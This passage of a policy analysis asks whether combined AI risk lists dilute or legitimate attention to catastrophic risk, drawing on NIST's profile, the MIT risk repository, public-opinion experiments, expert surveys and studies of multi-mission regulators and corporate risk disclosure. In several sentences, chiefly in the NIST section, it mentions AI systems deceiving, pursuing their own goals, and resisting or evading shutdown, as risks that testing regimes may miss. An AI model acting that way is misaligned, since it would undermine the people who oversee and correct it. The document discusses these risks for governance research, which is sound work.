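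The wording was too broad because it could cover harmless general knowledge, such as basic facts about the naturally occurring bacterium that causes anthrax. "Dangerous biological materials" could also mean anything from a pathogen that could start a pandemic to a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction.

It was too narrow because information is only part of the danger. An automated laboratory that could make a pathogen from scratch would give its user that ability without explaining anything. The center was also concerned about models that could coach a beginner through practical laboratory work.

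It recommended the term "CBRN Capabilities", limited to capabilities that could cause society-wide harm. It also wanted NIST to distinguish chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because each needs different safeguards. Listing the four separately would have lengthened the list from twelve risks to fifteen. So a group worried about catastrophic risk thought that more categories would make the advice more useful, which is some evidence against the view that a longer list must be vaguer.

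The center did share the critics' concern about limited resources. It advised organizations to start with the gravest biological risks instead of assessing every possible one. Its two examples were tools that make it much easier to bring back extinct viruses and tools that help people create new pathogens that could start a pandemic. This advice applies the argument behind the dilution claim to the risks within a single entry.

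In the final version, the entry is called "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and covers easier access to information or "design capabilities". This partly addresses the complaint that the entry was too narrow, although help with practical laboratory work is not obviously a design capability. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still share one entry. The entry's breadth is arguably a bigger problem than before, because NIST changed "other dangerous biological materials" to the broader "other dangerous materials or agents" and did not limit the entry to large-scale harm.

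The center also criticized the draft's suggested actions. It pointed to four that dealt with CBRN information in training data and argued that developers also need safeguards at every later stage. Its example was Evo, a model that can design genetic sequences. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from the training data. But they had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone could train it further. Less than a month after the release, someone had trained it on data about protein shells from a class of viruses that infect humans.

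The final profile still recommends checking training data, but it also recommends the release thresholds described earlier and monitoring for CBRN risks after release. Monitoring by the original developer would be of limited use for a model like Evo once other people had their own copies.

### No entry for loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the final profile. The draft came closer to the idea by including misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" in its definition of human-AI configuration. NIST dropped both from the final definition, which focuses on how people respond to AI, for instance by trusting it too much or becoming attached to it.

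NIST did not apply its rule against speculative risks very strictly to CBRN. Its description of that risk begins with "In the future" and cites research that found the language models of the time gave little more help than a search engine with planning a biological attack. NIST therefore listed a catastrophic risk even though the studies it cited had found little increase in danger.

One plausible explanation is that CBRN already had experiments to cite, even if their results were reassuring, and its dangers were familiar. If so, a combined list can give a catastrophic risk official standing before there is strong evidence of harm, consistent with the legitimation claim. But this may only happen if the risk already has an established group of researchers. Loss of control arguably needed official recognition more, but it did not get it from this list.

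The combined format alone doesn't explain the omission. NIST could have applied the same rule to a dedicated list, and the EU code, which also covers both kinds of risk, requires an assessment of loss of control. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's separate draft did not obviously make up for the omission either, since it is about misuse and a system can escape control without anyone misusing it.

Some of the profile's actions would help with loss of control anyway. NIST recommends that organizations set criteria for deactivating their systems and make sure they can do it. The tags on these actions are mostly for information security. A company that takes these actions will have a way to shut a system down, but nothing in them would lead it to test whether the system might resist or evade a shutdown. Work on listed risks can therefore help somewhat with unlisted ones, but it doesn't include the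 tests designed for them.

### Coverage across 74 frameworks

Finding out which risks lists tend to leave out requires comparing several of them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to compare such frameworks. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including NIST's profile. The researchers sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and found that frameworks covered eight subdomains on average, with a range from one to 20.

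| Kind of risk | Share of frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | More than 75% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | More than 75% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

The AI system safety domain includes unreliable performance and decisions that nobody can explain, as well as AI systems that pursue goals of their own. A framework could therefore count towards the 75 percent without mentioning any danger of catastrophe, so the high figure doesn't show that loss of control gets much attention. Another domain combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm with fraud and disinformation, so its figure wouldn't show how many frameworks cover CBRN risks either.

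The database is also little help in judging a risk's official standing, because 51 of its 74 documents are journal articles or preprints and another eight are conference papers. A risk can be common in academic lists even if no agency has anyone working on it.

The database also cannot show whether risks get more attention on lists of their own, because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk. A test of the dilution claim would need those documents for comparison.

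The database is more informative about when people expect harm to occur. The researchers classed 62 percent of the risks as arising after a system is deployed and only 13 percent as arising before. They warn that focusing too much on deployment could hide dangers that arise during development. A company that planned its tests around a typical framework might therefore miss a model that becomes dangerous while still in the laboratory.

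Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, but they suggest that organizations use the 24 subdomains "as a checklist during design reviews", and say that documenting a response to each relevant one can demonstrate due diligence. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which proposes a scheme for AI audits, points out that the MIT repository doesn't show how to measure any of its risks and was never meant to. A company could fill in all 24 lines of the checklist without running a test, and a reader couldn't tell from it which lines mattered most.

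## Surveys and experiments: whether attention to one danger lowers concern about another

Part of the dilution claim is psychological, so testing it requires studying how people react, not just how lists are worded. If people have a limited amount of concern, hearing about human extinction should make them care less about biased software, and vice versa. Political scientists have tested the first effect directly. Psychologists have tested a more general version on climate change, because COVID-19 suddenly gave people something more urgent to worry about.

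### Reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

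Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions to the stories. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so the second experiment asked about each separately. The third asked all three questions.

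The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings. A small P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
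| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

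The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. Six of the seven results for immediate harm also rose, although only one of them clearly by more than chance. At baseline, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, and they rated the impact of the two about equally.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Readers of the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, which fits the distraction argument. But the third experiment, which used the same question with a larger sample, showed a small rise. The 95 percent range, calculated from its published figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so any distracting effect is probably small.

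Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the paper. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

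The experiments also test the distraction argument better than the dilution claim, because no group read about both kinds of risk together, as readers of a combined list do. To test dilution, researchers could show some people an entry on loss of control by itself and others the same entry alongside eleven more, then compare how seriously each group takes that risk.

### What fits on an agenda

Survey participants can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions and a regulator has a fixed budget. Institutions may therefore have to drop one risk to take up another, even if nobody in them has become less concerned about the first.

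In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and identified 14 kinds of risk and harm, with bias and discrimination a frequent subject. They argue that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process, AI talks among the G7 group of wealthy democracies, gave priority to speculative catastrophes over these harms. They call this difference between research and policy a "visibility gap".

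The review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues is good evidence that researchers had documented many present harms. It is weaker evidence about governance, because they did not measure how much attention the summit or the G7 gave each risk, or estimate what the agenda would have contained if nobody had talked about extinction.

The summit's programme does give them some support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, and that other international and national processes were better places to deal with them. That was a sensible division of labour if those processes did the work, but otherwise present harms got too little attention.

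So Hoes and Gilardi could be right about the public while Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are right about governments. Public concern is only one influence on the agendas that officials set with ministers, advisers and companies. It is even further removed from how companies divide their effort, since in the multitask model a company responds to the rewards for each kind of work, which public concern affects only indirectly.

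Events in 2023 provide a rough test of what institutions do. Talk of extinction increased sharply that spring, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and many leading researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. Several measures of interest in present harms held up or rose afterwards:

- Policy: President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.
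- Money: In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- Searches: Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge in talk of extinction. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons were lower.

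These figures can't show whether present harms would have gained even more attention without the talk of extinction, because ChatGPT had also increased interest in AI generally. Swoboda and colleagues point to the same difficulty in the distraction argument: ChatGPT may have brought investment into AI, which then led to more worry about existential risk. A regression on the search data that adjusts for general interest in AI finds that interest in existential risk had little effect on searches for most topics. It links that interest with fewer searches for copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League, but it can't rule out other causes.

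The figures also stop in 2023. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and the British government did not drop bias from its institute's remit until 2025. At most, the figures rule out a quick and general collapse in support for work on present harms.

### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about one threat falls when another becomes more prominent. Psychologists developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Some research on the 2008 recession supports it, since people became more doubtful about climate change as they worried more about the economy.

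COVID-19 was a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown. If people can worry about only so much, their concern about climate change should have fallen.

Concern about climate change hardly changed. On three of four questions about how serious it was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent named climate change and 33 percent named COVID-19, although the two were almost level as threats to the UK.

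Attention to climate change, however, did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent before the pandemic to 0.064 percent from March to August 2020. This drop is too large to result only from new tweets about the virus increasing the total, because tweets with the word "covid" made up only 1.5 percent of it.

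*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) found the same split in data from the United States, Italy and China. Attention to climate change fell during the pandemic, but worry about it did not. By contrast, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) treats Twitter data as support for the finite pool of worry hypothesis. But tweet counts measure what people discuss, and people can stop discussing a danger without thinking it less serious. A fall in tweets therefore fits a finite pool of attention at least as well as a finite pool of worry.

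Some evidence even suggests that worries can go together. *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (2023) reports that people who were more emotionally affected by the pandemic also tended to see climate change as a greater risk. This may only mean that some people worry more than others about everything. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review, calls the evidence mixed for the hypothesis that attention to one danger lowers concern about another.

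The difference between worry and attention matters for AI risk lists because institutions depend heavily on attention. A minister who is as worried as ever about discrimination but spends the week on weapons risks has given discrimination less time. Evidence that worry holds steady therefore addresses only part of the claim that combined lists dilute attention.

Concern about climate change may also be harder to displace than concern about loss of control, which is a newer subject for most people. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the studies of the 2008 recession. However, their survey asked how serious people thought climate change was, which is not quite the same as how much they worried, and the protests and wildfires of 2019 may have offset some of the pandemic's effect.

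### When people have to choose

Polls on AI show the same difference. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady. Yet people place AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when pollsters ask them to rank important problems.

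Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. Participants answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Their choices were used to score each message relative to the others.

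Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

This method forces a choice, so some theme had to come last. A low score doesn't mean that people dismiss existential risk, and the test can't show whether hearing about jobs makes them care less about it. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single message about an AI therapist pulled the mental health average well below zero, and without it the average would have been about zero.

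Still, the results suggest that the public is more concerned about some catastrophic risks than others. Weapons drew more concern than extinction, perhaps because people can picture a weapon. NIST made a similar distinction when it listed CBRN risks but left out loss of control.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize people around everyday concerns and use the resulting political demand to reduce AI risks more generally. They do not conclude that campaigners should give up on catastrophic risk. Their strategy resembles the omnibus bill, in which popular measures help others pass, but they tested only the first step, mobilization. Someone who contacts a representative about jobs may want retraining programmes and have no interest in tests for loss of control. Participants in the study's focus groups also rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics.

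### Can experts rank a combined list?

Experts might cope better with a long list than the public does. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions repeatedly and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

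For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equivalent harm to something such as democracy or privacy. The severity score is the average level, weighted by these probabilities. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor, 30 percent of substantial, 15 percent of severe and 5 percent of catastrophic scores 2.55.

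If governments and organizations take no new measures, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They also estimated the chances if governments and organizations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest severity scores were:

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
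|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

AI that pursues its own goals, the closest entry to loss of control, went from about 17 percent to 9 percent.

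The combined list was useful because it put different dangers on one scale. A list of only catastrophic risks might well have left out false information, which came fifth. It might also have omitted inequality and environmental harm, which both stayed above 10 percent even with practical measures. The experts still distinguished between risks that such measures would reduce a lot, such as competitive dynamics, and risks that would largely remain.

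The results are weak as a ranking, though, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The order also depends on the measure: dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same severity score but differ by five percentage points in chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could push some risks across the 10 percent line, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. It is also far easier to imagine many of these risks causing a $100 billion loss than a million deaths, which may help explain why so many passed 10 percent.

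Different people also rated different risks. According to the supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 163 experts claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency and 34 in environmental harm. If people who specialize in a danger tend to think it worse than others do, some of the differences in ratings between risks may come from who rated them.

A separate question avoided this problem by asking all 272 experts to choose from the full list up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent picked, followed by concentration of power, which 23.5 percent picked. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have got 12.5 percent, so the experts agreed only moderately.

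The choices did not match the severity scores either. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five, and overreliance on AI came eighth although it ranked only twentieth by severity. Some of the difference may be due to who answered. But it also shows how a risk can score highly on its own and still be passed over when people can choose only three, as it might be at a summit with four roundtables.

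Saeri and colleagues gave every expert the same 24 risks, so their results do not compare a combined list with a dedicated one. A fairer test would give half the experts a list of only catastrophic risks and check whether they agreed more closely on the order than the other half. The study also did not ask what it would cost to reduce each risk or which measures would work, so a regulator could not decide where to spend additional money from even a reliable ranking by severity alone.

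The survey's designers decided against asking for a full ranking because ordering 24 risks is hard and gives unreliable results near the bottom. People who tried an early version found it artificial to rank anything beyond the top few. This favours a tiered list like the one in the EU code, which needs agreement only on the top few risks.

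## Agencies: how regulators with several missions perform

Biber's case study of the Forest Service could not show how often agencies with several missions neglect some of them. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) compared 144 US federal agencies to find out whether regulators that also do other jobs generally perform worse. The study was a doctoral dissertation in public policy and became a book in 2017.

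### A gap of nine points

Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office graded almost every federal programme, with help from the agencies in charge. Carrigan used only the part of each grade that measured whether a programme had achieved its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to their agencies and gave each agency an average score out of 100, weighted by the programmes' funding. He classified an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

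| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored 9 points below the other two groups combined. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 17 points, calculated from his published figures.

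The Cato Institute, a think tank, published a review of the book saying that multiple-purpose regulators scored 32 percent lower than other regulators and 17 percent lower than non-regulators. Those percentages seem to be how much higher the other groups scored. By the dissertation's averages, multiple-purpose regulators scored about 24 percent lower than other regulators and 15 percent lower than non-regulators.

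The George W. Bush administration awarded the grades, and agencies with more conservative leanings also scored higher. A difference in leanings about as large as that between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior corresponded to 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was studying. He adjusted for this, but his measure of political leanings often rated a whole department rather than each agency inside it.

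Combining other kinds of work did not clearly have the same effect. Carrigan repeated the comparison for six types of non-regulatory programme. Agencies that combined direct public services with other work scored 11 points lower, but those that combined research, purchasing or any of three kinds of funding with other work did not score significantly lower. Some of these estimates are imprecise. Agencies that mixed loan programmes with other work scored nearly 8 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

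### Both kinds of work suffered

Carrigan found that multiple-purpose regulators scored about the same, on average, on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on the rest (48.2). In the worked example of two competing tasks, by contrast, nearly all of the loss fell on the task with the weaker reward. The regulators' overall scores also showed no clear relationship with the share of money they spent on regulation.

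Carrigan takes this as evidence against the idea that these agencies generally sacrifice regulation to their other work. But the two averages could be equal even if half the agencies neglected regulation and the other half neglected everything else.

The standard explanation for poor performance is goal ambiguity, meaning that staff with several goals don't know which should come first. Carrigan tested it with government surveys from 2006 and 2008 that asked employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. In multiple-purpose regulators, 29 percent of employees strongly agreed that they did, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Controlling for these answers reduced the performance gap from 9.5 points to 8.2, or about 14 percent. When he compared agencies within the same department, the answers accounted for almost none of the gap.

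Carrigan thinks part of the remaining gap comes from work that is hard to coordinate. Two goals can conflict even though the staff pursuing them need each other's information. In 2010, for example, when critics wanted to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke told Congress that supervising banks helped the Fed do its job as a central bank, and that central banking improved its supervision.

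Carrigan thinks that combining functions can still be better than dividing them. His figures compare multiple-purpose regulators with agencies that do different jobs, so they don't show how well the same jobs would go if Congress divided them. Legislators may put two jobs in one agency because the work is closely connected, and such work may be difficult under any arrangement. A combined agency could therefore score low and still do better than two separate agencies would.

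### The agency blamed for the Gulf oil spill

The Minerals Management Service was the US regulator of offshore drilling in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig caused a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Service also leased seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from oil and gas. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced he would break up the agency, citing its "three distinct and conflicting missions".

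By this account, an agency that was supposed to expand drilling and collect money from it had little reason to slow drilling with strict safety rules. The Service's reputation made this explanation easy to believe, because government investigators had reported in 2008 that some of its employees accepted meals, trips and parties from the industry.

Carrigan argues that revenue collection affected the Service's safety record much less than most people thought, though he doesn't defend that record. Revenue and offshore energy were separate divisions, and few officials worked on both. Before the spill, would-be reformers wanted the divisions to work more closely together because they blamed the separation for the Service's poor revenue collection. The 2008 investigation also focused on staff in the revenue division, not on those who oversaw drilling.

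Another theory was that the Service had become dependent on industry fees. In *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments organize regulators, Carrigan and Poole (2015) point out that the fees in the Service's budget came from leases that were not producing oil or gas. If anything, the Service stood to gain by refusing companies permission to produce.

The conflict between leasing and safety is harder to dismiss because the same division handled both. Carrigan accepts that this arrangement allowed development to prevail over safety, but argues that this happened mainly because politicians and the public wanted more drilling, rather than because of confusion inside the agency. According to the Cato Institute's review, Congress nearly abolished the Service a little over a decade after creating it. A 1995 law on deep-water drilling then gave it a mission to increase leasing,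 and rising revenue kept Congress satisfied until 2010.

His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the combined structure was partly to blame. A separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians, but it might have resisted them better because it would have had no leasing targets to meet.

Until 1982, the government divided the work between the US Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management. Official inquiries found duplication, delays and disputes over who was in charge, and critics blamed poor coordination for the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue each year. The government created the Minerals Management Service to solve these problems.

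The separation that followed the spill did not last either. In July 2026, the Interior Department merged its leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Democrats and environmentalists objected that this reversed a key reform. A few days earlier, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) had reported that senior lawmakers feared the merger would weaken federal oversight. It is too early to know whether they are right.

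The history of regulators is a reason not to assume that a body dedicated to one AI risk would be a permanent alternative to a combined one. A government that loses interest in a risk can merge or close the body responsible for it. Critics of combined lists should allow for that possibility when they estimate how much effort a dedicated body would bring.

### Supporting and restraining the same people

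Carrigan (2018) found in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that agencies with more programmes performed worse. This was largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies.

The former US Immigration and Naturalization Service had conflicting missions. It was supposed to find and remove illegal immigrants while making it easier for foreign farm workers to enter the country. The Social Security Administration faced a similar conflict when Congress asked it to evaluate disability claims. Its staff had thought of themselves as advocates for the people they paid, and now they had to decide whose claims to reject. Carrigan found that employees in agencies with such conflicts were less certain how their work related to the agency's goals, which helps explain these agencies' weaker results.

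The finding only partly supports the dilution claim. Agencies with more programmes tended to perform worse, but much of the damage came from a particular kind of conflict that is more likely when an agency has more missions. Carrigan suggests that reformers concentrate on agencies with that conflict.

He also warns that the usual remedies have drawbacks. One remedy is to rank the missions, which can lead an agency to neglect those at the bottom. Carrigan and Poole cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which built a strong reputation by concentrating on approving new medicines. It paid less attention to medicines already on the market, leaving much of the job of dealing with unsafe ones to lawsuits. But ranking can work well for the mission at the top. The agency that insures American bank deposits responded effectively to pressure during the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s,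 in large part because it concentrated on keeping its insurance fund solvent.

The other remedy is to separate the missions, but this can leave nobody coordinating related work. Offshore oil regulation had this problem before 1982, and it recurred inside the Minerals Management Service when the revenue and energy divisions had too little contact.

Both warnings apply to AI. A tiered list is a ranking, so risks in the optional tier could get very little work even though they remain on the list. Separate offices for weapons risk and discrimination would need to keep each other informed. For example, the weapons office might persuade a developer to filter out more questions about pathogens. If the filter misreads some dialects or languages, it may also block harmless questions from the people who use them, so the discrimination office would need to know about the change.

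### Programmes are not entries on a list

Carrigan's results concern agencies that take on more jobs, and adding a risk to a document may or may not give an agency more to do. He counted programmes, which have their own budgets and goals, whereas an entry on a risk list may have neither. NIST named twelve risks in its profile without creating twelve programmes, and an agency with a single mission could work from a list of any length.

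The 2012 analysis also doesn't follow agencies before and after they gained a mission. It can't show whether a particular risk would get more effort from a dedicated body than from a combined one, which is the comparison needed to test the dilution claim. It can't test the legitimation claim either, because a risk that no agency was responsible for would have no programme to grade.

### When both missions are restraints

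A regulator responsible for both bias and weapons risk would be restraining the same AI developers to prevent two kinds of harm, so the conflict that Carrigan identified may be absent. His gap of 9 points would therefore be a poor estimate of what a weapons regulator would lose by taking on discrimination.

That conflict could still arise in other ways. A ministry might have to both attract AI companies and regulate them. Japan's nuclear safety agency was in a similar position before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A testing institute might rely on companies to volunteer their models for tests of weapons risk while also having the power to fine them for discrimination, which might lead companies to share less. The difficulty would come from combining voluntary cooperation with punishment, and it would be just as serious if the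 fines were for weapons risk.

There is less research on agencies whose missions are all regulatory. Carrigan and Poole describe Sharon Gilad's comparison of British and Israeli financial regulators before the 2008 crisis. Both had to stop banks from taking excessive risks and protect customers from unfair treatment. Politicians and the media pressed both to do more for customers, whose problems were more visible.

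Bank regulators in Britain and Israel both came under pressure to do more about how banks treated customers. Britain's Financial Services Authority wanted to be a world leader in regulation and had no strong attachment to either customer protection or bank stability, so it put substantial resources into new ways of regulating the treatment of customers. The Israeli regulator, part of the country's central bank, saw bank stability as its main purpose and resisted the pressure. The British agency neglected the banks' own risks, which left Britain more exposed than Israel when the financial crisis came.

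Among these cases, this is the closest parallel to a combined AI list. Unfair treatment of customers resembles a present harm, because victims can complain about it, while a banking collapse resembles a catastrophic risk that few people notice until it happens. The British case shows how the visible problem can take resources from the other, even when both require restraint. The Israeli regulator combined the same missions and avoided this, so combining them did not make neglect inevitable. But with only two countries to compare, it's hard to be sure that the regulators' sense of purpose made the difference.

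The US workplace safety regulator has spent much more time on rules about accidents than on rules about long-term illness, because accidents are easier to identify. Biber's theory predicts this kind of neglect.

Teams testing for bias and for weapons risk are most likely to compete for scarce evaluators. They may seldom need the same specialists, but they may well need the same engineers to build and run their tests, and the same few weeks of access to a model before its release. If a company allows three weeks and each team needs the engineers for two, one will have to cut its tests short. More engineers or a longer testing period would solve that problem, whereas a bigger budget would not have resolved immigration officials' conflict between helping farm workers enter and keeping them out.

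## Companies: how firms respond to long mandatory lists of risks

A company that faces a long list of risks can investigate each one, or it can produce documents that make it look as though it has. Sociologists call the second response symbolic compliance, an idea that comes largely from Lauren Edelman. Her *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not they changed who got hired.

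Edelman later found that judges came to treat these offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped write the standard that courts applied to them. But Edelman didn't think such structures were always merely symbolic, since people hired to run an office for show may take its purpose seriously.

In the multitask model, if a regulator measures a company's effort by a document, the company can earn the reward just by writing the document. Three older regimes offer some evidence on how often this happens with long lists: risk factors in US company reports, sustainability reporting in Europe, and the EU's rules for large online platforms.

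### Risk factors in US company reports

Since December 2005, most companies listed in the United States have had to include a section on risk factors in their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Smaller companies are exempt. The original rule required companies to describe "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". A single section may cover lawsuits, cyberattacks, natural disasters, climate change and the loss of key staff.

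This regime is looser than an AI law because companies only have to describe the risks, and the harm in question is to investors. It is therefore evidence of what happens to wording and information on a long list, but not of how much work a company does to reduce each risk.

In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026), Paul Atkins recalled that when he voted for the rule as an SEC commissioner in 2005, he and his colleagues expected companies to write two or three pages about what kept their managers awake at night. The lists soon grew much longer. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, collected 14,865 annual reports and found that the average risk-factor section grew from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011.

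They also measured how specific the sections were, using software that picks out names of people, places and organizations, as well as dates, times, percentages and sums of money. These details made up 5.57 percent of the words in 2006 and 5.22 percent in 2011, so the lists became vaguer on average. Going by these averages, the length rose by 44 percent and the number of specific details by about 35 percent. An investor could therefore learn more from the later lists but had to read more text to do so.

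Hope and colleagues reprint two examples that show how much risk warnings vary in detail. A manufacturer with plants in Portland and Suzhou told investors that 41 percent of its 2007 sales were foreign, that almost all of these were in dollars, and that it did nothing to protect itself against currency movements. Tennant, which makes cleaning machines, warned in 2010 that it might fail to "effectively optimize the allocation of Company resources to our strategic objectives", a warning that any company with more than one objective could give.

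### Whether investors still learn anything

The early evidence was fairly favourable to the SEC's rule. Research that Hope and colleagues review found that companies with more debt wrote more about debt, and companies whose share prices had been more volatile wrote more about risks specific to them. So managers were not simply copying a standard list.

Specific wording also seemed to matter to readers. When a company's section was one standard deviation more specific, its share price moved by an extra 0.08 percentage points in the three days around the report's publication, a small effect compared with the average movement of about 4 percent. Hope and colleagues also checked whether some lasting feature of the companies could explain the result. They compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its share price reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the section existed, and found no relationship.

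They also found a benefit for professional readers. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had to give optimistic, central and pessimistic forecasts for each share. A wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts should mean that the central one is more likely to be wrong. This held only for companies with specific risk sections, though the sample was just 627 observations from one bank.

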